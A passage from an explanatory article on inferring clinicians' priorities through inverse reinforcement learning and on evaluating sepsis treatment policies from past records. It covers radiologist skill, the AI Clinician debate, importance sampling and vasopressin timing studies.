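Differences in skill can produce this result. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have pneumonia. A skilled radiologist finds 10 X-rays suspicious, 9 of them from patients with pneumonia. A less skilled colleague finds 30 suspicious, 8 of them from patients with pneumonia. If both consider a missed case much worse than an unnecessary diagnosis, both will diagnose everyone whose X-ray they find suspicious. The less skilled radiologist diagnoses three times as many patients and misses two cases instead of one. An analyst who looked only at the diagnosis rates would conclude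 that this radiologist was more afraid of missing pneumonia.

To measure skill and preference, Chan and colleagues assumed that each radiologist gets a noisy signal of the patient's condition and makes a diagnosis if the signal is above a threshold. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the true condition. Preference is how bad the radiologist considers a missed case relative to an unnecessary diagnosis.

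| Estimate | 10th percentile | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Relative cost of a missed case | 5.60 | 6.71 | 7.91 |

A radiologist who considers a missed case of pneumonia 6.71 times as bad as a false diagnosis should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + 6.71), or about 13%. This threshold is about 15% for radiologists at the 10th percentile of that ratio and about 11% for those at the 90th, so the radiologists' preferences were fairly similar.

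In a simulation, giving everyone average skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in missed cases by 78%. Giving everyone average preferences reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on missed cases. The percentages come from separate simulations, so they need not add up to 100%.

The comparison of diagnoses and misses is strong evidence that skill matters because it doesn't depend on the full model, though the exact percentages do. The researchers could not check whether patients who received a diagnosis really had pneumonia, and they had to assume a particular shape for the signals. Their main results held when they used only the 44 of the 104 local hospital systems where patient assignment looked closest to random.

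Chan and colleagues point out that "preference" here includes outside incentives as well as values, and that a radiologist who misjudges their own skill would look the same as one with unusual preferences. A CIRL weight could also reflect outside incentives or mistaken beliefs about skill.

Whether doctors differ in preferences or in skill also affects what a hospital should do about variation. If they differed only in preferences, a single diagnostic threshold would make sense. In the simulations, imposing one made patients worse off on balance, because less skilled radiologists have good reason to diagnose more often. Combining the opinions of two radiologists closed about 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis, assuming their errors are independent.

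This design is harder to apply to whole hospitals because patients don't arrive at them at random. A city where ambulances take similar patients to whichever of two hospitals has space would come closer to random assignment. Even then, the analyst would need a way to observe mistakes, like the missed cases of pneumonia.

### One group's treatment policy applied to another

Another approach is to compare treatment policies directly. In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) propose learning a policy from one group of sepsis patients, such as men, and applying it to another, such as women. The difference between the policy's choices and the care the second group received would show how differently doctors treated patients with the same recorded measurements.

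The two datasets described are 9,306 intensive care encounters from MIMIC-IV and 54,594 patients from Mass General Brigham, a network of 12 hospitals in New England. The second could be very useful for comparing hospitals, but the planned comparisons are between groups that differ by gender, ethnicity, treatment guideline or insurance, not by hospital.

Jeong and colleagues leave the measured differences between groups, and all the IRL results, to future work. The paper's only numerical results measure how well an imitation model predicts treatment, and it doesn't identify the dataset they come from. The model scored 0.83 at distinguishing between 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, on a measure where guessing scores 0.50. Its typical error was 0.68 standard deviations for fluids and 0.41 for vasopressors.

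They do include graphs in which women tended to receive lower doses of vasopressors than men but similar amounts of fluid for most of the stay. The graphs don't adjust for how ill the patients were, so they can't show whether doctors treated comparable men and women differently.

Even a complete version of the analysis would measure differences in practice, not values. If the policy learned from men recommended more vasopressors for women than the women received, doctors might have put less weight on women's blood pressure, expected more side effects in women, or known something missing from the records. The planned IRL stage may not identify the reason, because the researchers also describe a reward they wrote themselves. It penalises death and dangerous blood pressure, and rewards a mean arterial pressure of 60 to 80 mm Hg. If they use this reward for every group, it will not show differences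 in priorities.

### When clinicians override software

Software that recommends treatments creates another kind of record, because it stores what the clinician rejected as well as what they did. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose five types of these rejections, or overrides. The last column shows how they suggest the software should respond to each type.

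| Type | Why the clinician overrides | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something missing from the record | Add the information |
| Judgement | Has the same information but disagrees | Revise the estimate of what is best |
| Workflow | Agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | Ignore when learning preferences |
| Protocol | Must follow a local rule | Record the rule |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to do it | Offer support |

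Only judgement overrides are good evidence of what a clinician values, and even these may come from a different belief about the treatment's effects.

In their main example, three clinicians respond to a recommendation for a heart failure drug. An experienced doctor accepts it after checking the patient's kidney function and potassium. A nurse practitioner who has never started anyone on the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The third clinician accepts it, but she accepts 95% of all recommendations. Simply counting these responses would treat the two acceptances as equal support for the drug and the referral as opposition to it.

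The software may stop recommending good treatments that many clinicians find difficult, a danger Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*. They give each clinician a capability score κ from 0 to 1 for each area of medicine, and weight that clinician's responses by β₀ + β₁κ. The constants β₀ and β₁ control how much capability matters.

Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians have a capability of 0.2 and reject the drug, while the other 15 have a capability of 0.9 and accept it. If we treat their responses as weighted votes, acceptance wins by 15 to 10.5 when β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1. If we raise β₀ to 0.5, rejection wins by 24.5 to 21. The correction therefore depends on constants that someone has to choose or estimate.

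A more serious problem for comparing values is that the method can confuse different values with a lack of skill. It measures a clinician's capability by how well the software's current reward model predicts their decisions. Suppose most clinicians put survival first, while those at one small hospice put comfort first. The hospice's clinicians would override many recommendations, get low capability scores and have less influence on the next version of the model.

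Singh and colleagues recognise that their method is circular, and propose checking the model against patients' outcomes. This would identify a model that recommends harmful treatments, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count, and the hospice will fail a check that uses only survival and hospital admissions.

The paper also acknowledges that an organisation's circumstances and its clinicians' capability are partly inseparable. For example, a practice that earns money from each referral may never have built the systems its staff need to start the drug themselves. Separating the two would require data from organisations with different payment systems and overlapping levels of skill. The proposal grew out of work with one deployed system, and the paper contains no validation results.

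The classification is still useful because its types closely match the rival explanations for differences between hospitals. Tan and colleagues list similar factors (expertise, institutional protocols and differences between patients) as reasons why IRL's assumption of nearly optimal decisions often fails in medicine.

### Asking for preferences instead of inferring them

A direct way to learn what people value is to ask them. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, estimate each patient's preference from a questionnaire and use it to choose treatments. Like CIRL, they score a treatment by a weighted sum of its outcomes:

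score = Φ(H) × efficacy + (1 − Φ(H)) × safety

H is the patient's estimated preference, and Φ converts it to a weight on efficacy between 0 and 1. A preference of 0 weights the two outcomes equally, while a preference of 1 gives efficacy a weight of 0.84. Patients can answer again before each stage of treatment, so the weights can change. Zhong and Wang give the example of a student with epilepsy who accepts a higher risk of seizures, and so gives up driving, to think clearly. After moving to the suburbs, the same student may accept thinking less clearly to lower the risk of seizures and be able to drive.

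An analyst could compare such weights with those inferred from doctors' decisions, but the scales would have to match. Strong agreement with "I would accept side effects for a better chance of recovery" doesn't show how much nausea the respondent would accept for a given reduction in tumour size. Questions about specific trade-offs would make the comparison more reliable. Zhong and Wang tested their method only in simulations, so there are no weights from real patients' records to compare yet.

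In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) propose combining the views of communities and physicians. Their model produces one score from each perspective and mixes them with a weight α, so anyone can see how much influence each group has. This is more open than fitting one reward to clinicians' decisions and leaving patients out.

However, the researchers simulated the preferences of both groups, and their algorithm sets α according to the quality of the feedback. α moved towards the physicians when community feedback became noisier, and towards the community when physician feedback became more biased. This weighting may improve predictions, but inconsistent survey answers are a poor reason to give a community less say in its own care. Templin and colleagues call for tests with real community input.

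Stated preferences also have weaknesses. People may give answers that sound respectable, or find that they want something different once they are ill. A hospital's written policy may describe what its managers hope for more than what its doctors do. Comparing stated and inferred preferences is therefore informative, especially when they disagree.

### Why a weight doesn't justify a practice

Even if an analyst ruled out every rival explanation and showed that one hospital gives side effects twice as much weight as another, this would only describe how the hospital makes decisions. It wouldn't show that the hospital is right, because IRL chooses the weights to fit the decisions. If the doctors had treated half as many patients, IRL would have produced weights that made those decisions look reasonable too.

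Outcome data alone can't settle the question. If the hospital that treats more has better survival but more severe side effects, judging which result is better requires deciding how much each outcome matters, and using the weights under examination to decide that would be circular. Outcomes are more decisive when one hospital does better on everything its patients care about. The other hospital's results are then probably worse because of its skill, resources or beliefs, not its weights.

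If parents should have a large say in the treatment of extremely preterm infants, it is a concern when the decision depends strongly on the hospital, whatever weights the hospital gives to the outcomes. Two families with the same wishes and prognosis should usually get the same decision. Evidence that each hospital applies its own values consistently would explain why their decisions differ, but would not make the difference fair.

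### A comparison that would support a claim about values

To make a convincing case that two hospitals have different values, an analyst should choose the decision, the outcomes, their scales and a range of plausible discount factors before seeing the results. The rest of the comparison would have four parts.

The outcome model should predict what a treatment does at each particular hospital, which takes a lot of data. In the preterm study, hospitals actively treated an average of about 23 infants each at 23 weeks. With survival at 33%, an estimate from 23 infants has a standard error of about 10 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 53%. At 22 weeks, 20 hospitals actively treated 79 infants between them. The other four treated none, so their records can't be used to estimate what active treatment would achieve at those hospitals.

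Statisticians often deal with small samples by moving each hospital's estimate towards the average. This reduces random error but brings back some of the error from pooling. In the cancer example, moving the side-effect estimates halfway to the average gives 0.15 and 0.25. The inferred tumour weights are then 0.57 and 0.44, although the true weights are equal.

The analyst should compare patients for whom both hospitals sometimes treat and sometimes wait, and should count those whom either hospital transfers elsewhere. The analyst should then combine the first hospital's weights with the second hospital's predicted outcomes. In the cancer example, this changes the first hospital's predicted treatment rate from 73% to 27%, the same as the second hospital's rate. The difference in side effects therefore explains the whole gap, without any difference in values.

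Suppose two hospitals' tumour weights are estimated at 0.60 and 0.50, each with a standard error of 0.04. The difference is 0.10, with a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.21, so the hospitals could easily have the same priorities. To get realistic standard errors, the analyst should resample the records and repeat the entire analysis each time, including fitting the outcome models. Each resample should draw doctors together with all their patients, because a thousand decisions by four doctors are weak evidence of how the hospital's next doctor would decide. The interval still won't account for missing information, or for other rewards that fit the decisions equally well.

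Interviewers should first ask doctors at both hospitals what they expect treatment to achieve. They should then present identical written cases that state the chances of each outcome, and ask what the doctors would recommend if staff, equipment and local rules were no obstacle. If the doctors still disagree, different values are a likely reason. If they agree, the hospitals probably differ in beliefs, skill or circumstances. The interviewers should record the answers before showing anyone the inferred weights. They should also ask patients or parents to judge the same cases.

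For example, doctors could be given a hypothetical case of an infant born at 23 weeks, with a 33% chance of survival and a 25% chance of survival without severe impairment. Doctors at a hospital that treats these infants less often might recommend treatment in this case as often as doctors elsewhere. If they had guessed beforehand that only 10% would survive, better information about outcomes might change their practice more than a debate about values would.

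## Sepsis: judging a treatment policy without trying it

What doctors value is a separate question from whether treating patients differently would save more lives. Researchers often begin to answer the second question with *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how well another would do. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, a system for choosing doses of fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

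### A policy that aims only at survival

They built the system from 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive care units. They split each stay, up to a maximum of 72 hours, into four-hour steps and grouped similar sets of measurements into 750 states. The 25 possible actions combined five dose levels of fluids with five of vasopressors.

Unlike IRL, this method started with a reward that the researchers wrote themselves: +100 if the patient survived, −100 if they died, and 0 before the end of the record. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. This policy used less fluid than doctors did and used vasopressors more often, 30% of the time compared with 17%.

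In the test data, the policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. We can roughly convert these values into mortality rates. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 and stays of about 14 steps, the final reward is discounted to about 87 for survival and −87 for death. The clinicians' value then implies a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of test patients who died in hospital, while the policy's value implies less than 2%. Changing the doses of two existing treatments is very unlikely to prevent about nine in ten deaths, so the policy's estimated value is probably far too high.

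Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. Like Tan and colleagues' similar finding, this may only mean that sicker patients receive higher doses.

### Reweighting past patients

The estimate of 84.5 came from a form of *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled the new policy. The weight of a record is

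the product over all steps of (probability of the recorded action under the new policy / its probability under the doctors' policy)

This extends the inverse probability weights described earlier to a whole policy. If the new policy always makes the same choice in the same state, a record's weight drops to zero if the clinician made even one different choice.

If a policy agrees with clinicians on 80% of steps, independently at each step, only about 1% of patients (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115) are treated as it recommends for 20 steps. Out of 10,000 records, that leaves about 115, each representing about 87 patients. If 23 of those 115 patients died, the estimated mortality is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 27%, which is too wide to detect most realistic improvements in treatment. With 70% agreement, only about 8 records would remain, so even a policy that matches clinicians' actions fairly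 often can be nearly impossible to evaluate.

The plain version divides the weighted total by the number of patients, so the estimate depends on how many records happen to match. If 130 records matched instead of 115 and all those patients survived, the estimated value would be about 113, although the highest possible value is 100. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead, which gives 100. This estimate always stays within the range of the observed outcomes, but it is biased in small samples. If only one record matches, for example, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

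Komorowski and colleagues used the weighted version and set the AI policy to choose its recommended action 99% of the time, splitting the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions, so no record has a weight of exactly zero. But each disagreement between the clinician and the policy makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, so most records barely affect the estimate.

The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

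(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, the result is the number of records. If ten records have a weight of 1 and an eleventh has a weight of 10, the result is 400/110, or about 3.6.

In the AI Clinician's test data, patients received close to the recommended amount of fluid about 36% of the time. If each match were independent of the others, we would expect none of the 79,073 patients to match the fluid recommendations for 14 steps. The actual number will be higher because a stable patient who needs no drugs can match the policy at every step, but many of those who match throughout will be people who were never very ill.

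### Why giving no drugs seemed to save lives

*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out a strange result in the original paper. Komorowski and colleagues had built 500 versions of their model, and in most of them a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone scored higher than the clinicians.

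For example, suppose a unit has 900 patients with mild illness, who receive no drugs, and 100 with severe illness, who all receive drugs. 45 of the mild patients and 40 of the severe patients die, so the real mortality is 8.5%. When weighted importance sampling evaluates the policy of giving no drugs, only the 900 mild cases match the policy, so the estimated mortality is 5%. The effective sample size is 900, which looks excellent, but it measures how evenly the weights are spread and doesn't show that every severely ill patient is missing.

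In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy reflects only the healthiest patients. They denied that the estimate for the AI policy has the same problem, because that policy gives more vasopressors than doctors do. They added that the AI policy recommends only fairly common treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended action.

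The reply shows that the AI policy does not simply recommend doing nothing, but the estimate of its value could still be wrong. Jeter and colleagues mainly objected that patients who die despite good care count against the clinicians, but hardly count against an AI policy that would have treated them differently. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the estimate drops records where the doctor and the AI disagree, whichever of them was wrong. If enough severely ill patients had received the recommended treatment, their larger weights would make up for the missing records. The dispute is therefore about overlap, meaning how often doctors chose the action the AI recommended, and 5% is very little. If doctors choose the recommended action 5% of the time at each of five steps, only about 3 records in 10 million will match at all five.

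Komorowski and colleagues also simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' own policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, almost the same as the real 22.5%. This is a useful check that the model reproduces the data, but it doesn't test its predictions for a policy that clinicians didn't follow.

### Other doubts about the AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system with one-hour steps, using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. In one patient they presented, blood pressure stayed below the recommended 65 mm Hg for hours while their version of the policy recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied, fairly, that this was a different model with a narrower group of patients, and that one case proves little. The patient's doctors had also tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, perhaps for a reason missing from the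 data.

The objection to four-hour steps is stronger. If a patient's blood pressure drops and a vasopressor restores it within the same four hours, the summary may show a normal pressure alongside the drug. The model could then learn to give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data.

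The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include short-term goals such as blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that improving such measurements can worsen survival, and that survival is what matters to patients. That is a good reason to use survival as the reward, but doing so makes evaluation harder because each stay provides only one reward.

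The selection of patients may have introduced another error. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, since their doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. They identified these patients as those who had received vasopressors, were no longer receiving them when the data ended, and died within the next 24 hours. Similar patients who came off vasopressors and survived stayed in the study. This rule could make stopping vasopressors look safer than it is.

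A few months earlier, some of the AI Clinician's creators had helped write a warning about such evaluations. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) grouped sepsis patients into 100 states and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times with different random starting points. The later policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. Either many treatments are about equally good, or the method can't reliably find the best one.

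They also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data had no records of similar patients going untreated, so the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment might be better than aggressive treatment, which was common but had poor results.

### Predicting outcomes instead of reweighting them

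A *model-based* estimate uses the records to predict how patients respond to each treatment, then calculates what would happen under the new policy, so it doesn't need complete matches. It usually varies less from sample to sample than an importance sampling estimate, but it can be consistently wrong if the policy leads to situations that the model predicts badly.

*Doubly robust* estimates combine the two methods. For example, a model might predict that 10% of patients would die under a new policy. In the weighted records that match the policy, the model predicts that 12% would die, but 16% did. The doubly robust estimate adds this 4-point error to the 10%, giving 14%. With enough data, the estimate is correct if either the outcome model or the doctors' treatment probabilities are correct.

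Gottesman and colleagues compared these approaches on the sepsis data, again with rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death.

| Method | What must be true | Result for the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Correct treatment probabilities and good overlap | Variation far beyond the possible range |
| Weighted importance sampling | The same, with enough matching records | Plausible values, but no clear advantage over doctors |
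| Model-based | Correct predictions for the new policy | About 70 |
| Weighted doubly robust | Correct predictions or correct probabilities, with good overlap | An apparent advantage over doctors |

The model-based value of 70 is not credible. With the discount factor of 0.95, even saving every patient would give a value of only about 50 for stays of average length. A value of 70 would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care within about a day. The doubly robust method retains some of this overestimate because it has few matching records to correct the model. The policy's apparent advantage disappeared when Gottesman and colleagues used weighted importance sampling without a model.

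None of these methods can correct for a hidden confounder, which would make both the outcome model and the treatment probabilities wrong.

The AI Clinician's data and methods are still in use. Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025), in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, changed how the model represents a patient's history but kept the MIMIC-III data, a survival reward and weighted importance sampling. They had 18,573 records of up to 20 steps and reserved 15% of them, about 2,800, for testing. If every test record had 20 steps and the policy agreed with doctors on 80% of steps, the policy would match the doctors' choices at every step in only about 32 records. At the dataset's mortality of 6%, about two of those records would end in death. Their algorithm avoids treatments that doctors rarely chose, which should increase the number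 of matches.

Mortality was 21% in Gottesman and colleagues' MIMIC-III data and 6% in the other study's data, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable. A higher score on a sepsis benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a new method would treat patients better.

### How a bad evaluation distorts inferred priorities

CIRL has the same problem when it estimates the feature expectations of candidate policies that no doctor has followed. It relies on an outcome model, so its estimates can be too optimistic in the same way as the model-based sepsis estimate.

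In the example of the 900 mild and 100 severe cases, if 80 of the severe patients would have died without drugs, the true mortality of the no-drug policy is 12.5%, not 5%. The table adds made-up figures for time with dangerously low blood pressure.

| Policy, per 100 patients | Deaths | Hours of low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' care | 8.5 | 200 |
| No drugs, true result | 12.5 | 550 |
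| No drugs, wrong estimate | 5 | 550 |

In the true result, the doctors do better on both outcomes, so their decision to treat is consistent with any two negative weights. The wrong estimate makes treatment seem to cause 3.5 deaths and prevent 350 hours of low blood pressure, which would make sense as a choice only if the doctors considered a death less bad than 100 hours of low blood pressure. An analyst could report this as a disturbing fact about the doctors, but the error arises because the records contain no untreated severe cases.

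A reward learned from clinicians also can't show by itself that a better policy exists, since IRL fits the weights to the doctors' own decisions. If another policy still scores higher, the doctors may have made mistakes, but the reward or the outcome model could also be wrong. Showing an improvement requires an outcome that people value independently of the doctors' choices, such as survival, and a trustworthy estimate of that outcome under the new policy. The AI Clinician's reward used such an outcome, but its evaluation didn't provide a trustworthy estimate of it.

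### Asking what the records can answer

One response is to limit which rewards are allowed. In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez keep only rewards whose policies perform reasonably close to past practice and can be evaluated with high confidence. They tested this in simulations and on decisions about taking patients off ventilators.

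This is a sensible safeguard for designing a treatment policy, but it is less suited to finding out what doctors value. Doctors may want to take patients off ventilators much earlier but lack the staff to do it safely. Their true reward would then favour a policy that can't be evaluated from the records, and the method would discard it.

Analysts can also check the data before evaluating a policy. *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?* (Sun, Chan and colleagues, 2023) fits several outcome models to the same records. If the models predict different results for a proposed treatment, there are probably too few similar patients, and more records would help. If each model predicts a wide range of outcomes for that treatment, better measurements would help more. The method covers only single decisions, so it doesn't capture how the number of matching records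 shrinks over 20 steps. Even when the models' predictions agree, a hidden confounder can bias them all in the same way.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, instead limited the policy to situations in which similar patients with low blood pressure had received different treatments. Searching 15,653 MIMIC-III stays for these situations reduced 102,844 time points to 19 *decision regions*. In each region, the policy chooses no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both, and everywhere else it follows usual practice.

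The effective sample size was between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Earlier attempts with the same data reached a few hundred at most. Some of the improvement may come from capping the largest weights, which raises the effective sample size but adds bias. Still, a policy is much easier to evaluate if it departs from usual practice only where doctors already disagree.

Clinicians can also read all 19 recommendations, and some of them look doubtful. In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any treatment may have been futile for these patients. But Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern and traced it to missing data, so a clinician would be right to question the recommendation. In another region, the policies recommended more fluids for patients who had already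 received a lot, although doctors may have held back to keep fluid out of the lungs.

The three policies came from three rewards, based on blood pressure, the risk of death and final survival. They largely recommended similar treatments, which is reassuring for someone choosing a treatment. But it also means that in most of these regions, IRL can infer little from doctors' decisions about which of the three goals they have.

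Zhang and colleagues also read the notes on 50 patients whose doctors had disagreed with the policy. The notes contained general plans, such as reducing vasopressors as tolerated, but no reasons for particular decisions. An analyst who searches old notes for doctors' reasons, to separate errors from missing information, may therefore often fail to find them.

### When to add vasopressin

In the more recent *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower question, when to add the drug vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Each hour, the model could either start vasopressin or wait. They trained it on data from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

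| | Clinicians | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The adjusted odds of death were 19% lower when clinicians' decisions matched the model's (95% interval: 9% to 27%). Testing at so many hospitals is a strength, but all the evidence comes from past records.

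The reward was again written by hand, and the result depends heavily on it. According to *OVISS*, a review on the critical care website The Bottom Line, the reward subtracted 20 points for death and added one for every hour survived, plus more for improvements such as lower lactate. Without the points for improvements, a patient who recovers and leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44. When the researchers gave every part of the reward except death the same weight, the model no longer produced a policy that scored better than the clinicians.

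The Bottom Line also notes that the algorithm could recommend vasopressin in situations where no doctor had given it, without any penalty. A hidden confounder could explain the entire result if it raised both the chance of matching the model and the risk of death or survival by a factor of about 1.5. Something a doctor noticed at the bedside could plausibly have an effect that large.

*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, advises caution because the benefit was larger than in randomised trials. Those trials found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. The odds ratio of 0.81 overstates the gap, because odds ratios exaggerate differences in risk when deaths are common. About 41% of the patients at the outside hospitals died, so the equivalent relative risk is about 0.88. This is just inside the trials' interval, so the results don't conflict,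 but the trials don't confirm the benefit.

VANISH, one of the earlier trials, had already tested starting vasopressin fairly early. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a review, reports that doctors in VANISH started it at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, below the OVISS model's 0.20. The trial did not show a significant reduction in deaths. The model might still do better by choosing the right moment for each patient, but it recommends the drug for 87% of them, which leaves less room for selecting patients.

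### Testing the advice on patients

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial, VASSPR, that compares starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine with waiting until it reaches 0.4. Hospitals use one threshold for a period and then switch, and doctors can depart from it when a patient needs something else. The trial tests whether starting earlier helps, not whether the OVISS model selects the right patients. But if the lower threshold brings no benefit, the model's main recommendation will be much harder to defend.

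The results of a trial of the model itself would also depend on how doctors respond to its advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) asked critical care physicians to choose treatments for sepsis cases with advice from an AI system. It compared how often they chose the treatment experts rated best with how often they would have chosen it by always following the AI's advice. Such a study can show whether advice improves decisions in the experts' judgement, but not whether patients live longer.

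Zhang and colleagues' decision regions would be a good place for a randomized trial of treatments. Doctors already use more than one option in each region, so assigning patients to these options at random would be easier to justify than testing an unfamiliar policy. The trial would also help with reward inference, because analysts could infer what doctors were trying to achieve from the measured effects of each option where doctors disagree, instead of from an outcome model's predictions.
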